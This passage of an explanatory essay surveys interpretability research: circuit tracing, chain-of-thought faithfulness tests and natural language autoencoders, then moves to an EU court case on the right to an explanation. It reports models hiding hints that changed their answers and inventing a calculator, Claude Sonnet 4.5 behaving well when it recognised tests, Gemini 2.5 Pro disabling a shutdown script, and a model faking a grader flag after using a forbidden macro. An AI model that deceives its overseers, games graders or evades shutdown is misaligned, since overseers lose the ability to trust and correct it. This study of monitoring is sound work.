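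If the model began to make mistakes, an engineer who believed the reply would look for a fault in the carrying step, which the model does not have. The inaccuracy would not matter to someone who only wanted to check that 95 was right.

### What the researchers' account leaves out

The two-path account is also a simplification. Lindsey and colleagues describe their diagrams as "highly distilled and subjectively determined", and *Circuit Tracing* divides the same calculation into three main paths, including one of medium precision. Both descriptions are several stages of simplification away from Claude's weights.

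The first stage replaces part of the model. A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so a list of active units explains little. The researchers therefore trained a stand-in, which they call a replacement model, to do the work of most of Claude's units with 30 million features. If $y$ is what those units produce at a given layer and $\hat{y}$ is what the features produce, training tries to minimize

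$$\sum_{\text{layers}} \lVert \hat{y} - y \rVert^2 + \lambda \times (\text{a penalty for active features})$$

The first term rewards accuracy, the second rewards short descriptions, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between them. On average, 235 of the 30 million features were active for each word or word fragment.

LIME's linear stand-in imitates only a model's outputs, near one input. The stand-in for Claude imitates the activity at every layer, so it has a better chance of matching the internal steps, but it is far from exact. Its error was 21.7%, where 0% is a perfect copy. Ameisen and colleagues also built a stand-in for a smaller research model with 18 layers, and its error was 11.5%. Even so, its most likely next word matched the small model's only 50% of the time, on a deliberately hard test that left out words the small model had predicted with more than 80% confidence.

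To study a particular prompt, the researchers then add back whatever the features missed. If a unit's true output is 7.1 and the features give 6.4, an error term supplies the other 0.7. The researchers also copy the model's attention instead of explaining it. With these corrections, the stand-in reproduces the model's output on that prompt exactly. But it would do so no matter how bad the features were, so the match is no evidence that the features describe the right steps.

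The corrections can hide what someone wants to know. In one example, the model refused a request, written in scrambled letters, for malicious software. Almost everything the stand-in recorded for those letters was error terms, so nobody could trace what had led to the refusal. In another, the model correctly chose option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended. The analysis showed that the model took the letter from the correct option, but not how it had identified that option, because that step happened in attention.

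The researchers draw the result as an attribution graph. Its points are features, words of the prompt, error terms and possible outputs, and its lines show how much each point contributes to another. Even a short prompt can produce millions of lines, so a program removes the points with the least influence on the answer. This usually cuts the number of points to a tenth and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by about 20%. For a prompt about an acronym, the graph scored 0.87 on the team's measure of completeness with 236 points, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27.

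Researchers do the last stage by hand. They name the features, group those that play the same role, and leave out the ones they consider boring, such as features that indicate the prompt is about mathematics. In the acronym example, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts, but only its first letter mattered, so the researchers treated them as one. They tried to automate the grouping but found no method good enough.

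The names researchers give to features can be wrong. The researchers first thought the "6 and 9" feature meant "the sum ends in 5", because of the text that tended to follow it. They found the mistake because they could plot the feature's activity for all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. No such complete list of inputs exists for a feature that seems to be about harmful requests, and Ameisen and colleagues expect worse errors there.

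Most of these simplifications are omissions, but some misrepresent the steps. In one case, features for Copenhagen and Denmark seemed to strengthen each other over several layers, and the stand-in compressed this into far fewer steps. Someone who read its graph would learn which concepts were involved but get the sequence wrong.

The researchers estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from that quarter, so the addition study is not evidence that most of Claude's answers can be explained so neatly. The graph for 36 + 59 could also have been wrong about Claude, because it describes the stand-in. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat every graph as a hypothesis and test it on Claude itself.

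### Swapping Texas for California

The clearest test used the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completed with "Austin". Claude might have gone from Dallas to Texas to Austin, or it might have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin. The graph contained the longer route, in which features for Dallas led to features for Texas, and these combined with features for naming a capital to favour Austin.

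When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in Claude, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they restored the Dallas features, suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California features found using a similar sentence about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento".

If the answer had depended only on a memorized link between Dallas and Austin, changing the Texas features should have made no difference, since the word "Dallas" was still there. A random disturbance might have changed the answer, but it probably wouldn't have produced the capital of California. So the Texas features affected the model's answer, though the graph also contained direct connections from Dallas to Austin. "Claude got to Austin through Texas" is therefore true but incomplete, and saying "only through Texas" would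 make it false.

Šekrst and Geld's *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) treats this experiment as the best available standard for checking an explanation, because the check does not depend on the explanation. The researchers observed the effect in Claude's own output, so if the stand-in misdescribed Claude, the effects it predicted would tend not to appear. But the features the researchers changed still came from the stand-in, so Šekrst and Geld think the experiment reduces the problem of explaining one model through another without removing it.

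The interventions also confirm the direction of an effect better than its size. The researchers often pushed features well beyond their normal strength, and places that were not American states needed a harder push than California. They usually tried an intervention at several layers and used the one with the largest effect. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes in the stand-in and in the original, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged considerably over further layers. Errors like these can more easily invalidate a detailed account of many small steps than an account of a few large ones.

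### Hints that the written reasoning leaves out

Claude described its addition after giving the answer. Many newer models write out their reasoning before answering, which researchers call a chain of thought. This text can affect the answer because the model uses its earlier words as input when it continues, and people hope to monitor models by reading it.

Lindsey and colleagues traced one case in which Claude's account of its work was accurate and others in which it was not. When Claude needed the square root of 0.64, the graph showed it working from the square root of 64, as its text implied. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it could not compute, it claimed to have used a calculator that it did not have. In another version of the cosine problem, the user suggested that the final answer was 4. That answer was supposed to be five times the cosine, so Claude worked backwards from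 4 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Claude gave a different cosine to match.

Tracing every answer like this would take too long, so most researchers add a hint to the question and, when the hint changes the answer, check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. This tests whether the reasoning reports the inputs the model relied on, but not whether it describes the internal steps accurately. Chen and colleagues ran the best-known version in 2025, with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

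Young repeated the experiment on 12 models that anyone can download or use through a public service. He gave each model 498 multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint. For any given question, every hint pointed to the same wrong answer. In three of the hints, he attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, told the model it had chosen that answer in an earlier conversation, or presented it as the result of unauthorized access to the answer key. In the other three, he hid the answer in the question's metadata, said that an automatic grader expected it, or moved it to position A.

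The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Young had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether their reasoning acknowledged the hint, and compared its judgments with the results of a second method that searched for keywords and referred unclear cases to three other models.

| Model | Hint acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Hint acknowledged, by keywords and three models |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 90% | 98% |
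| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75% | 95% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68% | 99% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 40% | 37% |
| All 12 models | 70% | 83% |

The choice of judge matters, and so does the wording of the hints. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in one experiment and about 75% in the other. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that his judge accepted more things as an acknowledgement. Such a rate depends on the test as well as the model, so quoting it as a fixed property of the model would be a mistake.

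Some of the switches to the hinted answer may also have happened by chance, because adding any text to a question can change a model's answer. In those cases, reasoning that did not mention the hint would be accurate. But chance probably cannot explain why models acknowledged the stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, the professor 53.9% of the time and their own supposed earlier answer only 35.5% of the time.

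By a rough keyword count, the reasoning mentioned the hint about 87.5% of the time and the final answer about 28.6% of the time. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young concludes that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement, but a final answer is usually a short summary, and nobody had asked for a list of influences. Either way, a user who reads only the final answer will usually not find out about the hint.

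Later experiments suggest that written reasoning is more trustworthy when a model needs it to reach the answer. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) compares a hint that states the answer with one that the model has to work out, such as 7 × 3 − 20, with A standing for 0 and B for 1. A model can use the first hint without mentioning it, but to use the second it generally has to write out the calculation, where a reader can see it. Scott Emmons and colleagues had found this pattern in Google's Gemini models in 2025, and it held across eleven models in the new experiment. Claude's addition fits the pattern too. Claude could add 36 and 59 without writing anything down, so its description did not have to match the method it used.

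*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tests whether models' answers depend on the steps they write down. It covers 16 leading models. For the general-purpose ones, removing a step changed the answer less than 18% of the time. For OpenAI's o4-mini, a model trained to reason, the figure was 74% to 88% on five of six tasks. But a step can accurately describe how the model reached its answer even if the answer doesn't depend on writing it down. For example, a model might classify a film review as negative in one pass, then write down the phrase that decided it. Deleting that sentence would not change the classification.

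Training can also make models mention hints more often. In examples from *CRoS* (2026), a model correctly calculates a probability as 0.234375, notes that the question's metadata gives 0.24609375, and then adopts the wrong figure. A model trained in another way adopts the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Both models are wrong, but someone who reads the first model's reasoning can see why. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that where and how a hint is given also affects whether a model mentions it, so a good score on one kind of hint may not carry over to another.

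### Evidence that a self-explanation draws on the real cause

Suppose a model changes its answer because of a hint, but its explanation does not mention the hint. The part of the computation that produced the explanation may never have used the hint, or may have used it without mentioning it. The text looks the same in both cases. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) proposes a standard for telling the two cases apart by looking inside the model.

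He tested four small models on 2,116 multiple-choice questions. Each question began with the claim that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three of the models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When the models then explained their answers, three of the four cited the expert in at most 1.8% of their explanations, and the fourth did so in 6.4%.

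Researchers usually offer three kinds of evidence that a computation uses some piece of information. Eftekharizadeh accepts each kind only if the result is stronger than in a control that is as similar as possible in every relevant way except the information itself.

One kind of evidence is that a few components of the model account for most of an effect. But those components might matter for producing any fluent sentence, so the control is a set of similar components from the same layers. In his experiment, the chosen components did not stand out clearly enough from the control set.

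Another is that copying activity from the run that produced the answer into the run that produces the explanation changes the explanation. Almost any foreign activity might do that, so the control is to copy activity from a run in which the expert named a different option. The original activity moved the model's predictions by 0.194 on his scale and the control activity moved them by 0.189, so nearly all of the effect came from the disturbance, regardless of which option the expert had named.

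The third is that one can read the information off the model's activations and change the explanation by editing them. In the model Llama-3.2-3B, a pattern of activity indicated the expert's choice very accurately. Erasing it moved the model's predictions by about 0.28% as much as changing the expert's choice would have. This effect was tiny but measurable, and larger than that of a random pattern with similar geometry. Eftekharizadeh then scrambled the labels for which option the expert had named and fitted a new pattern in the same way. The new pattern reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, although it carried no information about the expert's choice.

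One model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed one of the tests, but Eftekharizadeh reports two problems with the result. The edit to the real pattern was about 3 times as large as the edit to the scrambled one and about 12 times as large as the edit to the random one, which could account for the difference. Changing the expert's choice also changed whether the expert agreed with the model's answer, so the test could not separate the two effects. By his standard, passing is necessary but not sufficient to establish a connection between the explanation and the cause. Failing shows only that no connection has been established, since the explanation might draw on the cause through a route the test missed.

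The Texas experiment gave stronger evidence partly because its prediction was so specific. Switching on California produced Sacramento, which a disturbance unrelated to California would be very unlikely to do. But that experiment tested how an answer was produced, rather than an explanation of one. For the addition problem, Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude computed 95 and compared that with its reply about carrying. The comparison shows that the reply is wrong about the steps, but not whether Claude used the two paths at all to produce the reply. Testing that would require controls like Eftekharizadeh's.

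### Full reverse engineering or useful partial accounts

If the best accounts of a large model are partial, researchers have to decide how much more accuracy to aim for. For years many of them hoped to reverse-engineer whole networks. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in an influential essay, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025), that it had given up that aim in favour of what it calls pragmatic interpretability. The team argues that the field's useful results have come from very incomplete understanding, and that near-complete reverse engineering still looks far out of reach. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda, Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead.

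They mainly object to how researchers measure progress. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which describe a model's activations with a small number of features, much as the replacement model does. They kept reducing the error of these descriptions but could not say how useful a lower error was. Nobody knows whether an error of 21.7% is low enough for any particular purpose. They learned more when they tried to use the features. They had expected detectors built from a few features to work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

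They recommend choosing a concrete task that stands in for the real goal, trying the simplest methods first, and judging an explanation by whether it helps. One of their examples is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of bad behaviour in Anthropic's tests for harm and deception had dropped to 0%, but it had also become better at recognizing tests, and it behaved well when it recognized one. Researchers found a direction in its activations that correlated with recognizing a test. When they subtracted that direction, the rate of bad behaviour rose to about 8%. The researchers needed to know only that the direction affected the model's behaviour, not how the model recognized tests.

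In another example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was meant to shut it down before it had finished a set of mathematics problems. Nanda and colleagues read its written reasoning, which suggested that the model was confused by conflicting instructions. When they changed the prompt to say that shutting down took priority over everything else, the model always complied. Written reasoning can be unfaithful, but they used it only to form a hypothesis, which they tested by changing the prompt. The test showed that the conflict in the instructions affected whether the model disabled the script, whatever steps the model went through.

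This resembles Páez's proposal to judge understanding by successful use, but truth still matters. Nanda and colleagues accept predictions as tasks, so an explanation can count as useful if it correctly predicts a result that could have been different. They also praise an exercise in which one group trained a model to have a hidden goal and other researchers had to discover it, so a convincing but false account of the goal would have failed.

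One commenter on the essay objected that people who look for practical benefits rarely make the most important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes in small steps. Nanda and colleagues concede that undirected research might produce the largest breakthroughs, and they want part of the field to continue it. But they think too many researchers already prefer it, and they suggest checking every few weeks whether a project has led to anything testable.

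*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a reply to the essay, makes a different objection. Methods that look inside a model take more resources than methods that don't, and if researchers judge both only by performance on a task, they will keep whatever scores well, whether or not it produces understanding. This is a real danger when the task is narrow. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that scores perfectly because it detects sentences like "I should lie now", and would miss a model that deceived people without announcing it. They recommend checking regularly whether the task still tracks the goal, but this helps only if somebody can think of the ways it might fail to.

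Lindsey and colleagues defend open-ended study by arguing that the hardest part is often thinking of the right hypothesis. Once someone suspects that a model estimates a sum and works out its last digit separately, simple tests can check the idea. But the obvious guess was that the model carries the one, and the model's own explanation would have encouraged that guess. Nanda and colleagues partly agree. They consider sparse autoencoders good for discovering the unexpected but weaker when researchers already know what they are looking for. They also report that Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic prefers to explore freely and use concrete tasks as a final check.

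How much accuracy is enough depends largely on whether someone wants to find a problem or rule one out. A partial account can reveal a hidden goal or a reliance on hints, which an intervention can then confirm. But a partial account cannot show that a model has no such problem, because the problem may lie in what the account leaves out. Lindsey and colleagues say that if their own method found nothing wrong with a model, they would count that as only modest evidence of safety, because the method could easily have missed something. The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the same limit. It showed that the 0% rate was misleading, but the true rate could still have been higher than 8%, because subtracting the direction only partly removed the model's ability to recognize tests.

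## Translating a model's internal states into English

To report that Claude got from Dallas to Austin through Texas, researchers had to name its features and sort them into groups by hand. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) automatically describes a model's internal state in English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained NLAs for three Claude models (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026), and Anthropic uses the method to examine new models before release. Slava Chalnev, who independently built a very similar system, reported in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* (2026) that its outputs were often plausible but were usually guesses about the surrounding text rather than good descriptions of the state.

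### From numbers to English and back

A state here is the list of activations, usually thousands of numbers, at one layer of a model and one point in a text. An NLA uses two more copies of the model. The first, the verbalizer, receives the state in place of a word and writes a few short passages about it. The second, the reconstructor, estimates the original numbers from those passages alone.

If $h$ is the state and $\hat{h}$ the reconstruction, the error is $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$, the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. The reconstructor learns to reduce it by gradient descent. The verbalizer tries different descriptions, and training makes it more likely to write the kind that led to small errors. The method's main attraction is that it doesn't require correct descriptions of states, which nobody has.

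Researchers report an NLA's success as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average of all the states, so the denominator is the error from ignoring the description and guessing the average every time. If the average error is 0.5 for that guess and 0.15 for the reconstructions, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. A perfect reconstruction would score 1. The NLAs for Claude scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

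### Keeping the descriptions readable

A description can have a low error without being readable English, or even having any connection to the state's meaning. In some early runs, the verbalizer's output became garbled while the FVE kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevent this in two ways.

The researchers began with a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 read hundreds of thousands of text snippets, each cut off at a random point, and listed what a language model would probably be "thinking about" there. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the corresponding states, and the reconstructor to produce the states from the summaries. This training alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. But Opus saw only the text, not the states, so its summaries were guesses, and the researchers admit that their instructions suggested to Opus what to say.

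During the rest of training, a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to the style it learned in the warm start. If $q$ is the probability that the warm-started verbalizer gave to a possible next word, and $p$ is the probability now, the penalty is

$$\sum p \ln \frac{p}{q}$$

over all possible next words. Suppose the verbalizer now always writes a word that used to have a probability of one half. The penalty is $\ln 2$, or about 0.7. If the word used to have a probability of one in a thousand, the penalty is about 6.9, so a code made of unlikely words has to reduce the error a lot to be worth using.

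The researchers also checked whether the descriptions hid codes in normal-looking sentences. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their parts and translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so the reconstructor was mostly using the descriptions' meaning rather than their exact wording.

### A rhyme, a wrong language and a hidden motive

One experiment used a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 usually ended the second line with "rabbit", and the NLA's description of its state at the end of the first line already referred to a rabbit. To test whether Claude was planning the rhyme, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into numbers. The researchers then took the difference $\Delta$ between the two results and added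 it to Claude's real state:

$$h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. With a strong enough push, Claude stopped writing "rabbit", and its most common endings were "mouse" and "house". The change succeeded only about 50% of the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". When the researchers replaced the whole state with the edited reconstruction instead of pushing it, Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the researchers used an NLA for the layer in which earlier work had located the planning.

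NLAs also helped to explain a real fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation, the NLA descriptions referred to Russian before Claude had reached the word "vodka", and Claude still answered in Russian when the researchers changed that word to "champagne". In five such conversations, the descriptions kept referring to the language that Claude later used, and hardly ever to other foreign languages. The researchers suspected that somebody had translated training questions into English but left the answers in the original language. They later found training data of this kind.

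Anthropic's public announcement *Natural Language Autoencoders* (NLAs, 2026) reports a test in which an AI auditor, without access to the training data, had to discover a motive that researchers had planted in a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They had trained the model to exploit supposed flaws in the program that scores models' answers during training, for example by adding chocolate to every recipe. The auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% without one. But the NLA's verbalizer, which writes the descriptions, started as a copy of the altered model, which had been trained on invented research papers about those flaws. Some of its descriptions may therefore have come from what it had learned rather than from the state it was describing.

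### False details

Many of the statements in these descriptions are false. The description of the carrot couplet quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", which were not in the prompt. Researchers call such inventions confabulations.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the statements in the NLAs' descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the source text. The descriptions were still informative. When another model was given only a description and ten possible continuations of the text, it picked the real one at least 96% of the time.

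One of their examples shows how both can be true. The source text gives Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicates that the text is about someone's real name, but gives the name as Kristopher Ellis and then as two other names. Ross argued that a child who believes humans came from apes understands evolution only through the true beliefs she draws from that one. A reader of this description is in a similar position and needs to know which parts to ignore.

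Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models and found that the rate rose as reconstruction improved. The two studies used different models and counted false statements differently, but neither found evidence that better reconstruction makes the statements more accurate.

### Four states with swapped descriptions

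Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can identify a state without correctly describing what the state does, and that reconstruction, which tries to recover the state's numbers from the description, tests only the identification. They imagine a description with two parts. The first links the state to apologetic words, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second describes it as the model's decision to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to recover the right numbers. If so, the score would not change if the second part were deleted or replaced with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class. If the second part does affect the reconstruction, it raises the score when it brings the numbers closer to the right ones, whether or not it is true.

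The problem is clearest when every description is false. Suppose a model that writes verses has only four states, each a pair of numbers, and each state makes it end the line with a different animal. The verbalizer always gives each state the same wrong description, which belongs to one of the other states.

| State | The model is about to write | Description | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | rabbit | "planning to write *mouse*" | (1, 0) |
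| (0, 1) | mouse | "planning to write *fox*" | (0, 1) |
| (−1, 0) | fox | "planning to write *hen*" | (−1, 0) |
| (0, −1) | hen | "planning to write *rabbit*" | (0, −1) |

The reconstructor has learned that "mouse" goes with (1, 0), "fox" with (0, 1) and so on, so its error is always 0. Guessing the average state, (0, 0), would give an error of 1. The FVE is therefore 1, just as it would be if all four descriptions were correct.

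Lek and colleagues use four states arranged like these to show that a true description may not improve the reconstruction score. Suppose a description correctly narrows the ending to "rabbit" or "fox". In their setup, as in the released NLAs, the reconstruction must have length 1, like the states. If the reconstructor guesses (1, 0), its squared error is 0 when the answer is "rabbit" and 4 when it is "fox", an average of 2. Without any description, the same guess has errors of 0, 2, 4 and 2 across the four states, which also average 2. The description rules out half of the possibilities, but the score doesn't improve because the two that remain lie in opposite directions.

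### What the warm start can guarantee

One reply to Šekrst and Geld is that the warm start gives words their ordinary meanings. A verbalizer that has learned to write "rabbit" for the rabbit state would incur a penalty for switching to "mouse", and would gain nothing if the reconstructor already maps "rabbit" to that state. This makes a wholesale swap like the one in the table very unlikely. The tests with paraphrases add little here, because a consistent swap of meanings would survive translation into French. The reconstructor would map *souris* to the same state as "mouse".

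But the penalty measures only distance from the warm start, so if the warm-started verbalizer already tends to write something false, the penalty helps to preserve it. Zhang and Turner (2026) tested what happens when the summaries are bad in *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?* They trained NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and changed only what they asked Claude to write for the warm start.

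In one version, every summary ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." Training removed this sentence completely within 100 steps, because descriptions have a limited length and a fixed sentence carries no information about the state. In another version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into its summaries. After 200 steps, only 0.6% of descriptions still mentioned Carthage.

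In one version, the researchers asked Claude for summaries that were related to the text but entirely false. One such summary, for an advertisement about Latin American textile art, placed the craft's origins in Portuguese fishing villages. The NLA warm-started on these summaries reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one with a normal warm start. But a Claude model judged only 0.7% of the first NLA's claims about the text to be correct. For the normal NLA, the figure was 7.6%, down from 21% before reconstruction training. Training therefore removed statements that did not help reconstruction but kept false ones that did.

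This is close to the swapped example in a real network, except that Claude almost always quoted the last word of the snippet correctly, even when asked for falsehoods. *Some observations about NLA explanations* reports that the final paragraph of a description, which covers the last word, seemed to matter most for reconstruction. Zhang and Turner trained another NLA on only those final paragraphs, and it reached an FVE of 0.67. A few true words may account for most of the score. Either way, a high FVE is almost no evidence that a particular sentence is true.

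Zhang and Turner used one small model and relatively little data. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 makes far fewer mistakes, but its FVE of 0.61 is lower than theirs.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) took 1,517 specific claims from a released NLA's descriptions, changed each to a false alternative, and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. The reconstruction clearly got worse for only about 2% of the claims. The true share is probably higher, because the test detected a topic known to be in the state only 28% of the time.

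Dingeto also built small artificial cases in which he knew what each state contained. In all five runs of standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed what he calls private codes, meaning that the reconstruction depended on false wording. He exposed the codes by giving the descriptions to a separate reconstructor that had not trained with that verbalizer. In the parts that carried codes, the share of claims that the reconstruction depended on fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims remained useful. The separate reconstructor would also fail on the four swapped descriptions if it had learned the ordinary meanings of "rabbit" and "mouse". This makes it a better test than paraphrasing, though it could not catch a mistake that both reconstructors had learned from the same summaries.

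### What interventions can confirm

An intervention would expose the swap in the table. The rabbit state's description contains "mouse". If we change that word to "fox", the reconstructor turns "fox" into (0, 1), which pushes the model towards its mouse state, and the model writes "mouse". Anyone who trusted the descriptions would have expected "fox". In Anthropic's experiment, Claude's rhymes did move to "mouse" and "house", so its NLA had almost certainly not swapped those words.

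Šekrst and Geld accept this evidence but fairly point out that it comes from steering the model, not from the reconstruction score. The rabbit experiment supports one claim about one state, and each further claim needs its own test. An NLA makes such tests easier, because anyone can edit a sentence and use the reconstructor to compute which numbers to change.

Interventions are harder to interpret when a description attributes a belief or a motive to the model. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was given instructions with a formula that rewarded even numbers. When the user asked for an odd number, the model usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. It then gave odd numbers more often than it did under random steering. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so it cannot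 have worked just by making a particular word more likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the state might be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a disposition to give a certain kind of answer, since all of these could respond to the same steering. The experiment was also fragile, and did not seem to work on the version of Claude that Anthropic offers to developers.

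The same question arises about whether Claude suspects that it is being tested. Anthropic found signs of suspicion in 16% of tests for destructive coding, though Claude never expressed it in those tests, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The rate fell or stayed the same when researchers made test prompts more realistic, and it changed as expected when they steered Claude towards or away from awareness of testing. Šekrst and Geld argue that a state that only detected artificial-looking prompts would behave the same way. They conclude that Anthropic's advice to verify the descriptions works for ordinary behaviour but fails for suspicion, hidden goals and deception, where it is most needed.

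These experiments do not establish that the model has a belief, but an auditor may not need to establish that. In the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers removed a direction associated with recognizing tests and showed that a 0% rate of bad behaviour was misleading. That result holds whether the direction represented a belief or only how the prompt looked. The Russian replies also came from a real model without a planted fault, and the training data confirmed the explanation.

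Their objection is stronger for motives. In one training task, the instructions to Claude Mythos Preview forbade a programming shortcut called a macro. The model used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True". The NLA's descriptions presented this as a trick to mislead a grader. That may be right, but the model might instead have written the line by habit to match the instructions. Researchers could repeat the task with a clear statement that nobody will grade the work. If the line disappeared, that would support the deception explanation without proving it.

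*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) tested whether NLA descriptions help to predict what changes a model's behaviour. In one case, the open model Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two parameters in the code from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30. For many such cases, they gave an AI agent a conversation and a proposed edit and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Agents with access to an NLA did no better than agents that saw only the conversation.

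The descriptions almost always covered both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but they explicitly connected the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. We would expect this if NLAs identify states better than they explain them. Two other tools that read activations did not help either, so the difficulty may lie in predicting behaviour from a model's states at all, rather than in describing those states in English.

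### Reading for themes

Anthropic advises people to read the descriptions for themes, give more weight to claims that recur at several points in a text, and confirm findings by other methods. Some evidence supports the first two recommendations. According to Zhang and Turner, the Opus 4.6 NLA was right about the text's themes 64% of the time, about named people and things 28% of the time, and about other details 24% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that recurring claims were more likely to be true.

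But all of these figures are for claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. Nobody has comparable figures for claims about what the model is doing with the text. Reading for recurring themes is also a good way to avoid only those errors that vary, such as invented details, and it doesn't catch a consistent misinterpretation. In the four-state example, the verbalizer would write "mouse" every time the model was planning "rabbit", so the false claim would recur as reliably as a true one.

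To make the descriptions more accurate, Lek and colleagues replaced the single reconstruction with a model of all the states that a description allows, so that a true but partial description earns credit. The share of unsupported or contradicted statements fell from 78% to 61% for one model and from 81% to 73% for another, while the descriptions remained similarly useful.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) rewarded true claims and penalized false ones directly, using another model as the judge. Doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague. Doing it only for the last 50 steps made checkable claims substantially more accurate without much loss elsewhere. The judge could reward only claims it could verify from the text, so it did not reward true claims about the model's motives.

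They also found a use for NLAs that does not depend on any account of motives. They asked the small model Qwen3-8B to identify an essay writer's native language or the period when a book was written. It usually did better when it read an NLA's descriptions of its own internal states than when it read the text itself, so the states evidently contained information that the model could not report when asked. Training the NLA for longer did not always bring out more of this information. Accuracy on the books' periods rose at first and then declined, while the reconstructions kept improving.

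Šekrst and Geld suggest publishing each description in two fields, one for what identifies the state and the other for what the state supposedly does. For the description about bad news, the words "sorry" and "unfortunately" would go in the first field, and "deciding to soften bad news" would go in the second. Anything in the second field would count as a hypothesis until an intervention supported it. In this example, someone would have to change the state and find that Claude delivered the news more bluntly.

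## A refused phone contract and the legal right to an explanation

A researcher can test a description of a model's state by changing the state and seeing what happens. A person rejected by an automated system usually cannot do this, and knows only what the company tells them. European Union law sets a minimum for what the company must tell them. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that law in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a dispute over a phone contract that would have cost 10 euros a month.

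A mobile phone operator in Austria refused to give a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract or extend one because an automated credit check had rated her as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that specializes in such checks, had carried it out. The company gave CK a score and told her that certain social and demographic data about her had received "equal weighting". Austria's data protection authority ordered the company to tell her more. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected the rest.

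Telling a customer that her data had "equal weighting" can be true and still explain very little. Suppose a company gives her up to 100 points each for age, sex and address, and averages them. If she gets 60 for age, 50 for sex and 10 for address, her score is 40. The factors have equal weight, but she cannot tell from this that her address lowered her score.

In October 2019 a federal court ruled that the company had not told CK enough, or at least had not properly explained why it couldn't. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had complied, although the company had given her no further information. CK challenged the city's decision in Vienna's administrative court, which appointed an expert to work out what the company had to tell her. The expert's list included the data the company had used, the formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor,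 and the ranges within which different data received the same value.

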